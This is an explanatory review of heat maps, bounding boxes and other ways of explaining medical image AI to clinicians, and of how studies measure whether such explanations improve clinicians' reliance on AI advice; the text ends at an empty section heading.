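# Alternatives to heat maps for explaining medical image AI to clinicians

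## What does a heat map or bounding box tell a clinician, and what does it leave out?

Medical image AI is software that analyses radiographs, CT scans, mammograms, skin photographs and similar pictures and returns a finding: a suspected fracture, say, or a probability of cancer. Hospitals mostly use it as clinical decision support, meaning that the software supplies information or advice about a particular patient while a clinician makes the decision and answers for it. (US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, however good its explanations, as Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists.)

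A finding alone gives a clinician little to check, so developers add explanations, which usually mark a region of the image. A heat map, or saliency map, colours the regions that most influenced the prediction. A bounding box is a rectangle around the region that the tool presents as its finding. Developers hope that clinicians who see the marked region will follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

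### From an image to a score

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour picture), and outputs a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. The standard design is the convolutional network, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes as a series of layers that turn an image into a list of probabilities. Each layer slides small learned filters across the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones respond to larger structures, and the last step converts the final feature maps into the scores.

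Developers usually train such a network on labels for whole images. A training radiograph is labeled "effusion" (fluid around the lung) without marking where the fluid is, as Qiu (2026) notes in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*. The network's output therefore includes neither a location nor a reason, and any explanation requires an extra step.

Suppose a 67-year-old woman has a cough and a mild fever two days after abdominal surgery. The ward doctor orders a chest radiograph, and the AI returns "pneumonia, 0.82" with a warm-coloured patch over the lower part of her right lung. The doctor can see a whitish haze there too. She may have pneumonia, as the AI says, or the haze may be atelectasis, a partly collapsed piece of lung, which is common after surgery and calls for different treatment. The score and the patch would be the same in either case. A useful explanation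 would help the doctor tell the two conditions apart.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most widely used ways to produce that patch. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it to work on a wide range of convolutional networks without retraining them.

The calculation starts from the pneumonia score, $y^c$, and the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, $A^1, A^2$ and so on. For every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $k$, the program computes a gradient: how much the score would rise if the response in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of the feature map, which gives one weight per map (engineers call each map a channel):

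$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(i,j)} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Next it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero. That last operation is the ReLU in the formula:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose the network had only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.3. In a cell over the lower right lung, the maps have values 4 and 2, so the cell scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4 and appears in a warm color. In a cell over the heart, the values are 1 and 3, so the score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.4. Negative scores are set to zero, so this cell stays blank.

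Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted only the regions that raise the score, and because the maps located objects less well without this step. As a result, the map doesn't show the ward doctor anything in the radiograph that counted against pneumonia.

Finally, the program enlarges the small grid to the size of the image by interpolating between cells, which produces smooth contours but adds no detail. DenseNet-121, a network widely used in chest radiograph research, turns an image 224 pixels wide into a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. If the radiograph covers 35 centimetres of the patient, each cell covers 5 centimetres of chest, and the grid can't show where in a cell a one-centimetre nodule lies. A larger input helps only a little. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta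 and Cambria, 2026) used 320-pixel images and got a 10 by 10 grid, again with cells 32 pixels wide.

There is a further catch with networks of this type, whose last step averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights. Take the map before the negative values go, and call its value at each cell $M_c(u,v)$. On a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, with $z_c$ the class score and $b_c$ a constant, Chapagai and colleagues give the identity

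$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

The map shows the score spread across the image. It adds the location of the evidence, which the score alone does not give, but it provides no independent evidence that the score is right.

### Occlusion maps and bounding boxes

Occlusion is the more direct method. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left a ball visible, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top answer became "tennis ball". On the ward radiograph, the program would cover the lower right lung and check whether the model's output of 0.82 falls.

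Occlusion maps take much more computing time than Grad-CAM. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lung CT scan of 128 × 128 × 128 points, which the program blanks out in blocks of 4 × 4 × 4. This produces a map of 32 × 32 × 32 values and takes 32,768 runs of the network, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward one. Occlusion maps can also be hard to interpret. No real chest contains a grey square, so some of the drop in the score may come from the unnatural image rather than from hiding that part of the lung.

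A bounding box can come from two different sources, and it looks the same on screen either way. One is a detector, a network that learns from images on which people have drawn boxes and then outputs its own boxes with scores. A detector's box is its prediction and doesn't explain that prediction. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) used a detector called Faster R-CNN to find lesions in synthetic mammograms, and added heat maps to explain the detector. Regulators also distinguish computer-aided detection, which finds the location, from computer-aided diagnosis, which classifies what is there. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a model can be good at one task and poor at the other.

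The other source of bounding boxes is a heat map. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a rectangle around the largest connected patch. These boxes tend to be too big. Qiu compared them with 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn on ChestX-ray14, a public set of chest radiographs. The median Grad-CAM box had 2.8 times the area of the radiologist's.

Qiu also tested whether the model's boxes scored any worse when moved elsewhere (shifted, placed at random or centred), which chest radiograph researchers had apparently never done. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box scored perfectly, since the heart is always in much the same place. For the other seven findings, boxes from Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM beat the best of the moved boxes on only two to four. In a similar test on a second dataset, three radiologists did so on four to seven findings, so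 the test can be passed. Part of the model's apparent ability to locate disease therefore comes from disease tending to appear in the same places.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model computed, is easily confused with its plausibility, or how convincing it is to a person. Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, who call faithfulness "fidelity", give the example of a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information printed in the image's background. A heat map highlighting that text would be implausible but perfectly faithful.

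A heat map can show a clinician that a network relied on the wrong evidence. In an example from *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a network wrongly reported a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), and all four explanation methods compared highlighted a chest tube. Chest tubes are used to treat pneumothorax, so the network had learned to detect the treatment. A radiologist who sees the tube highlighted has good reason to discard the finding.

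A map that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous because, as Durak and colleagues point out, nothing on the screen distinguishes it from a good one. A clinician can judge plausibility by eye, but testing faithfulness requires altering the model or the image. One test scrambles the network's learned weights and checks whether the map changes. Several popular methods have failed it because their maps changed little, but Grad-CAM passed in experiments by Chapagai and colleagues. Another test compares the map with an occlusion map. On this test, Grad-CAM did better than earlier methods but still matched only loosely. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 to 0.220 for the earlier methods, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

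Plausibility and faithfulness can conflict. Qiu built a new kind of map that matched the radiologists' boxes better than Grad-CAM did when compared at equal box size, but it was less faithful to the classifier. Maps can also be implausible. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), one radiologist scored explanations, including Grad-CAM maps, for 60 chest radiographs on a scale from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3, and most got 0. This is one person's opinion, but the radiologist specifically objected that the maps often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs.

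Everything so far concerns local explanations, which account for one prediction on one image. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, for instance that it relies on chest tubes whenever it reports a pneumothorax. A ward doctor needs the local kind, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs the global kind. Many local maps viewed together can suggest how a model works in general. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs, and the heat maps repeatedly highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network had learned a gender stereotype from its training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training pictures, accuracy on new ones rose from 82% to 90%. The heat maps succeeded here, but they helped developers who had many images and could retrain the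 network, whereas a clinician has to make a decision from one image.

### What the map leaves out

In the ward example, the warm patch lies over the lower right lung but does not show which feature there the network responded to. The patch would look the same whether it was the haze, the blurred edge of the diaphragm, or a monitoring lead across the chest. The map also doesn't show how the feature supports the diagnosis. Haze at the base of a lung fits both pneumonia and collapse, and the doctor would separate them by further signs, such as whether the lung has lost volume. Nor does the map show what would have changed the answer. An occlusion map comes a little closer, because it shows how the output changes when a grey square covers part of the image, but the doctor wants to know the effect of a fainter haze or a sharper diaphragm. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged from the start that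 their map easily found the cat in a photograph but left it unclear why the network had chosen "tiger cat".

Clinicians have to fill these gaps themselves, and they don't all do it the same way. Gandomkar and colleagues showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps for 20 lung screening CT cases, five of which the AI had got wrong, and asked them to describe the highlighted areas in the words they would use in a report. The radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of the 41 distinct areas they described.

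That figure needs careful interpretation because it required agreement among everyone who had labelled the area. Average agreement was much higher, between 50% and 72% depending on the group of cases. The radiologists also saw only a single slice of each scan, so they couldn't follow a round spot through the neighbouring slices to see whether it was a vessel. They knew the AI's conclusion too, which may have influenced their wording. Still, near-perfect agreement came only on vessels and on one patch of diaphragm or rib, all of it normal anatomy. Experts interpreted the same highlight differently on the nodules, which the diagnosis depends on.

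### Do the maps at least point to the right place?

In the best-known check, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues ran seven heat-map methods on chest radiographs with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others did the same task as the human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was about a quarter worse than that of the three benchmark radiologists, and its hit rate (how often the hottest pixel fell inside the outlined area) was 29% worse. It performed worst on findings that were small, multiple or oddly shaped.

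For consolidation, the filled-in lung that pneumonia typically produces, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the human benchmark did. The network was excellent at recognising when a support device such as a tube or pacemaker was present, but the heat map's hottest pixel landed on the device only 36% of the time, so a correct answer can come with a misplaced map. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the heat-map method caused the misplacement.

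In later work on the same images, radiologists still located findings more accurately than AI methods did. Gosai and colleagues told general-purpose AI models which findings were present and asked the models to point to them. GPT-5 pointed to the right place 49.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the Grad-CAM baseline and 80.1% for radiologists. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The Grad-CAM result has held up better. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues reported a similar hit rate of 57.5% for a newly trained network, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

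They mainly asked whether a sensible-looking map is a sign that the finding is correct. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the margins of the image, and tested whether that separated true findings from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, Grad-CAM maps from the convolutional network scored 0.48 at the hospital that supplied the training images, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence scored higher at all three, at 0.61 to 0.69, and adding the map to the confidence measures never raised the score by more than about 0.01.

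Checking for concentration on the chest is a cruder test than a radiologist's assessment, and no radiologists took part in this experiment. But the reason for the failure also applies to the woman on the ward. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence in the lung, just as a true finding does, so the patch on her image would be in the right place whether she had pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Only experiments with clinicians can show what they do when they see such a patch.

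### The other formats

Other kinds of explanation try to supply some of what the patch leaves out. For the same radiograph, the doctor might get:

- similar past cases: earlier patients' radiographs that resemble hers, with their confirmed diagnoses;
- prototypes: typical images, or parts of images, of pneumonia to compare with her lung;
- a counterfactual image: her own radiograph, altered just enough to change the AI's answer;
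- a concept-based explanation: the named clinical features behind the score, such as consolidation or lost lung volume;
- a written rationale: a paragraph justifying the diagnosis, or a chain-of-thought explanation that sets it out in steps;
- an interactive explanation: one that she or he can question, correct or steer;
- a different order of events: the AI's answer only after the doctor's own, or a case for pneumonia beside a case against it.

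## How can one tell whether an explanation improved reliance?

Suppose a ward doctor looks at the warm patch on a heat map and agrees with the AI that the patient has pneumonia. That one decision doesn't show whether the patch helped, because the doctor might have diagnosed pneumonia anyway, and the patient might actually have a collapsed lung. To judge the explanation, an experimenter needs many cases with known diagnoses, and preferably a record of what each clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer.

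### Agreement and mistakes

The easiest measure to calculate is adherence, the share of cases in which the clinician's final answer matches the AI's. It doesn't require knowing whether the AI was right, but this is also a weakness, because a clinician who always agrees with the AI, even when it is wrong, scores 100%.

The other measures account for whether the AI's advice was correct. Over-reliance is following incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

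Automation bias, in which the clinician lets the AI's output stand in for their own judgement, is one possible cause of over-reliance. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, describe two kinds of error that result: errors of commission, such as accepting the AI's finding of a pneumonia that isn't there, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a nodule because the AI didn't flag it. Omissions are a particular worry in imaging because a tool that reports no finding usually has no patch or box to show, so nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

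Wrong AI advice can make radiologists much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

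### Why the better format depends on the AI

In an invented example, clinicians shown explanation format A follow the AI 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. With format B, they follow it 95% and 70% of the time, respectively. The table gives the expected results over 100 cases for a mediocre AI and for a good one.

| Format | Cases the AI gets right | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Appropriate decisions |
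|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| B | 80 | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| A | 95 | 85.5 | 3.5 | 89 |
| B | 95 | 90.25 | 1.5 | 91.75 |

Clinicians make a larger share of appropriate decisions with format A when the AI is mediocre and with format B when it is good, although their behavior with each format is the same for both AIs. If $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, the share of appropriate decisions is $0.9p + 0.7(1-p)$ for A and $0.95p + 0.3(1-p)$ for B. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.89.

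Researchers often plant extra AI errors in their experiments to get enough of them to study. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, made the AI wrong on 30% of cases. An explanation format that does worse in such an experiment could still do better in a hospital where the AI is wrong on 3% of cases.

But format B isn't necessarily the better explanation. Clinicians who always followed the good AI would make 95 appropriate decisions, more than with either format, while contributing nothing. When the AI is accurate, anything that makes clinicians agree with it more often raises the total. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes laypeople who judged moles better with AI help, largely because they deferred to a model that was usually right.

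The gap between the two follow rates is more informative about the explanation itself. It is 60 percentage points for A and 25 for B, so clinicians using A are much better at telling good advice from bad. The gap also stays the same when the AI improves, unless clinicians change their habits, which they may well do.

The total number of appropriate decisions also gives every mistake the same weight, even though a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan are not equally harmful. With the good AI, format B leads clinicians to reject 4.75 fewer correct pieces of advice than format A, but to follow 2 more wrong ones. Format A is therefore still the better choice if following wrong advice does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

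Total appropriate reliance can be misleading. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations had much the same effect on agreement whether the AI was right or wrong, so there was no evidence that they helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

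### The clinician's first answer

Follow rates also fail to distinguish cases where the advice changed the clinician's mind from cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two with a measure that requires clinicians to answer each case twice, before and after seeing the advice.

The measure consists of two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often a clinician who starts out wrong switches to correct advice:

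$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance is how often a clinician who starts out right resists wrong advice:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, AI wrong}}$$

Each entry is a number of cases, and a perfect clinician scores 1 on both ratios. The ratios exclude cases where the clinician and the AI are both right or both wrong at the start.

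In the earlier example of format A with the mediocre AI, suppose the only possible diagnoses are pneumonia and a collapsed lung. One clinician's first answer is right on 60 of the 80 cases that the AI gets right, and she keeps all 60. She switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the other 20, so her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6. On the 20 cases that the AI gets wrong, her first answer is right on 16 and she keeps 14 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 14/16, or about 0.88. She ends up with the AI's wrong answer six times, but the advice misled her on only two of those cases, because she had already made the same mistake on the other four.

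A less skilled colleague starts out right on 40 of the 80 cases the AI gets right and 14 of the 20 it gets wrong. He switches to the AI's correct advice 32 of the 40 times it could correct him and never switches to wrong advice, so he scores 0.8 and 1. Both clinicians follow the AI on 90% of the cases it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. These identical follow rates don't show that the AI helped him far more, raising his right answers from 54 to 86 and hers from 76 to 86.

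Judging a format requires both ratios, since an explanation can improve one while worsening the other. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports an online experiment in which 126 people classified images. Explanations shown alongside the AI's confidence made participants better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice. If the experiment had measured only over-reliance, the explanations would have looked like an improvement.

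The method asks clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, which may change how they treat that advice. Some researchers use this effect deliberately to reduce over-reliance, but it means the results may not carry over to software that shows its answer immediately. The ratios can also be based on very few cases. If the AI is right on 95 of 100 cases, at most five are left for measuring self-reliance, and fewer if the clinician also gets some of them wrong.

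When the answer is a number, "right" and "wrong" don't fit well. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician relied on the model when its estimate was better than the clinician's own, or didn't rely on it when it was worse. They also calculated the weight of advice, which is how far the clinician's estimate moves towards the model's, as a share of the initial difference between the two. A clinician who first says 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 215 has a weight of 0.75.

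Sometimes nothing in the image or the explanation shows whether the clinician or the AI is right. Even an ideal decision-maker would then make some mistakes, and it would be unfair to blame the explanation format for them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore proposes as a benchmark the performance of an ideal decision-maker who combines the person's first answer with the AI's advice in the best possible way. The baseline is what the AI or the person would achieve alone.

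### Right according to whom?

A doctor who overrules wrong advice can still make the wrong diagnosis. For example, if a patient has a collapsed lung and the AI reports pneumonia, the doctor would be right to reject that advice but wrong to diagnose heart failure instead. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the 86 appropriate decisions with format A could include anywhere from 72 to 86 correct diagnoses.

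Researchers don't classify this case consistently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and set out the main scoring schemes. The traditional scheme records only whether the AI's answer and the final answer were right, so it would count the doctor who wrote "heart failure" as over-relying on an AI whose answer the doctor had rejected. Reporting diagnostic accuracy next to the reliance figures is safest. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, go further and judge an explanation meant to guide reliance by how well the person and the AI perform together.

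All of these measures also assume that the correct answer is known. Baltay and colleagues tested what happens when it is in doubt. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee radiographs from a public collection, with and without an AI that matched the collection's labels on 70% of the images. One radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images, judging 23 indeterminate and finding disease in five that the collection listed as healthy.

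AI help raised the students' accuracy against the original labels from 60.4% to 65.3%. On the 27 images that the new panel considered clear, accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from the indeterminate images, and the findings on over-reliance also changed with how the researchers handled those images.

The danger is greatest when the AI has learned from the same labels that researchers use to score people. If those labels miss a type of disease, the AI will tend to miss it too, and the scoring will then count agreeing with the AI as correct and spotting the disease as an error. The students' behavior doesn't show how clinicians would behave, but the scoring problem would be the same with expert readers. The new labels are also open to dispute, because the panel members often disagreed before they conferred.

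### Why ratings and preferences are weak evidence

Asking clinicians whether they trust, understand or like an explanation is much easier than measuring reliance. Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The two are only loosely connected. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how far they relied on the AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice, whether right or wrong.

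More trust isn't always good, either. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured clinicians' trust. Explanations raised it in five, made no significant difference in three, and could raise or lower it in two. Whether the increases were good depends on how often the AI deserved the trust. In one of the ten studies, explanations made 41 medical practitioners accept an AI's recommendations on chemotherapy prescriptions more readily but didn't help them identify the incorrect ones.

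A survey of 33 physicians and medical students (about 15% were students) shows how much preference and safety can differ. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) compared eight ways of explaining a chest radiograph diagnosis: a heat map, a bounding box, a written report, a chatbot, and four combinations of these. A bounding box with a report came first on all four questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored 4.18 for being understandable and 3.88 for being usable in practice. Heat maps scored 2.73 for being understandable, below the 3.24 for a diagnosis with no explanation.

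The physicians also saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis in each format. Across all formats combined, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses. Even with their favourite format, the box and report, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

These figures can't establish which format is safest. Each format had only one wrong diagnosis, so a difference between formats could easily come from the particular radiograph. Wagner and Schlippe also don't report what physicians answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis, so some may have made the same mistakes without it. The survey does show that a format can get the best score on every rating and still leave clinicians accepting many wrong diagnoses.

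Clinicians' ratings of their own understanding can also mislead. Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the machine*, interviewed 27 clinicians (ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists) about AI readings of retinal scans. According to Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the clinicians often thought they understood the AI's outputs better than they did. When a case was complex and the AI was wrong, explanations appropriately lowered experienced clinicians' trust, but less experienced clinicians' reactions were mixed.

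Clinicians also disagree about what makes a good explanation. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, no two clinicians' ratings of the same explanations met the usual statistical threshold for moderate agreement. Ud Din and colleagues report that participants in that study complied with the AI 86% of the time, even when its classification was deliberately wrong.

There is some evidence that clinicians' own ratings of explanations are useful. When Nicolson and colleagues asked the ten clinicians in their study afterwards whether the explanations had helped, those who said yes had mostly become more accurate, with a correlation of 0.74. But the group was small, and nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

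### What the 2026 review counted

Ud Din and colleagues published the fullest survey of this research in May 2026. They searched five databases up to November 2025 and included 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image AI. Almost half of these studies were published in 2025.

Most of the work is about attribution methods, which score parts of the input by their influence on the prediction and usually display the scores as a heat map. These methods appeared in 37 studies. Only 11 studies covered example-based explanations, which the reviewers define to include counterfactual images, and 6 covered concept-based ones. Some studies tested more than one kind.

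The studies are also small, with a median of 10 clinicians. The largest group had 118 people, but the reviewers note that they were non-experts rather than clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, 25% as moderate and 15% as low. The high-risk share is partly due to their rule that any study with fewer than ten clinicians counts as high risk, however well designed. The rule is crude but reasonable, because one or two unusual readers can change the result of a study that small.

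The reviewers then took the studies that had measured each outcome directly and counted how many reported a benefit.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear preference for a format | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
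| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Safety" here means whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong AI predictions. This is half of appropriate reliance, and only 6 of the 51 studies tested it explicitly. Their results were much less positive than the others in the table. The only two positive results came from one research group, in experiments with 10 and 16 clinicians, and both involved formats designed specifically to make people think more carefully.

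The results for diagnostic decisions look much better, with 23 of 34 positive, but some of the positive ones compare clinicians who had an AI and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. In one of the positive experiments, 35 neurosurgeons raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% when they had both. The AI's answer alone raised it to 87.7%, and the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. To credit an explanation with an improvement, researchers have to compare clinicians' performance with and without it, while keeping the AI and its answers the same.

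The reviewers conclude that example-based and concept-based explanations look more promising than heat maps. That is a reasonable lead, but their counts aren't enough to rank the formats. The studies differ in task, specialty and outcome, so the reviewers couldn't pool the results. Also, the study they treat as the strongest evidence for example-based explanations tested 118 non-experts.

Experiments with better measures exist, but few have tested clinicians. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested laypeople or online workers. The 22 experiments had about 309 participants on average, and roughly half used the ratios based on a first answer.

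The review's inclusion criteria also shaped its results. Ud Din and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies in English in which software had produced the explanations. They left out experiments with handmade explanations, which can't show how well a real explanation method works but let researchers control exactly what the clinician sees, including the quality of the explanation. The reviewers therefore excluded the largest such experiment they found, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, some of them with heat maps and wrong AI suggestions.

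## How much do heat maps and boxes change clinicians' decisions?

In several experiments, including the mammography experiment that Ud Din and colleagues left out, clinicians saw the same AI answers with and without a heat map. The results so far set a low baseline for other kinds of explanation to beat.

### Experiments in which the map added nothing

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists read 15 mammography examinations and scored each breast from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were deliberately wrong, six by one point and two by two. One group saw only the suggestions. A second group could also open a heat map, and a third could open the heat map and a bar chart of case features, such as the shape and margin of a mass. Four more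 groups had all the explanations but watched different videos, or none, about the strengths and weaknesses of AI.

The radiologists gave the right score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the groups with and without heat maps, and the videos made no significant difference either. The radiologists hadn't ignored the maps. They opened them in 83% of the cases that had one, usually before looking at the AI's suggestion. (They had less use for the bar chart, which they looked at for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.)

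The experiment split 92 people into seven groups of about 13, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone also got the wrong suggestions on the same breasts, so part of the drop from 78% to 28% may reflect harder images. The participants believed they were using a real AI system, but a senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, marking the areas most likely to look diseased. This strengthens the result in one respect, because it can't be due to software highlighting the wrong place.

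In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues used a real AI and real maps. They asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to decide whether the tumour in each of 25 brain MRI scans was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. Six dropped out partway. The neurosurgeons answered three times for each scan, first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing a colour map of the regions that had influenced that answer. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 ways of making such maps and chosen SmoothGrad, the one most faithful to their model.

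The AI's answer raised the neurosurgeons' average accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Adding the map raised it by another 0.8 points, or one more correct scan for every five neurosurgeons, which could easily be due to chance. With both, the neurosurgeons were right on 88.5% of the scans, about what they would have scored by copying the AI, which was right on 88% by itself. They changed their minds only when they disagreed with the AI, and their answers became more like the AI's.

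Jin and colleagues think the maps failed because they included no reasons or descriptions of clinical features, so the neurosurgeons couldn't spot a wrong answer. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 31% of the changes of mind that the maps prompted were mistakes. How sensible a map looked could also mislead the neurosurgeons. On average, they rated one map's agreement with their own judgement at 3.1 out of 10, although the AI had graded that tumour correctly. They rated another at 6.7 when the AI was wrong, though Jin and colleagues raise a doubt about the reference diagnosis for that scan. The study's design slightly disadvantaged the maps, because the neurosurgeons had one chance to revise their answers before seeing the maps.

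Several smaller experiments in Ud Din and colleagues' review had similar results. Natali and colleagues added colour-coded maps to an AI's predictions for 16 orthopaedists, who became no more accurate. Gulum and colleagues found the same with ten radiologists looking for lesions on prostate MRI. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer predictions, adding confidence scores and then maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed versions than with the plainest one, and found them harder to understand. Their trust in the AI didn't change significantly.

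A few small studies were more favourable. Two before-and-after comparisons, with four and nine clinicians, reported better accuracy. Famiglini and colleagues found that 16 clinicians did better with maps built from low-level image features, in the usual colours, than with maps built from higher-level ones, so a poor result for one style of heat map may not apply to others.

Clinicians may also fail to consult an explanation when they most need it. Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eyes as they received safe and unsafe AI recommendations, and found that the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The recommendations concerned treatment in intensive care, so the finding may not apply to clinicians who read medical images.

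### In working hospitals

Participants in a reader study know that no patient depends on their answers, but Carlile and colleagues put an AI with Grad-CAM heat maps into a working emergency department, to help physicians recognise COVID-19 pneumonia on chest radiographs during the pandemic. The model was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, according to Ud Din and colleagues. The physicians got the AI's answer and the map together, and neither seems to have influenced their decisions, so the deployment is weak evidence about whether a map improves how physicians rely on an AI's answer.

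Liu and colleagues had more success with a real-time AI that graded the narrowing of neck arteries on ultrasound and used heat maps. They reported significantly better diagnoses across three centres. Here too, only a comparison with the AI's answer without heat maps could show whether the maps contributed.

### Where radiologists' gains came from

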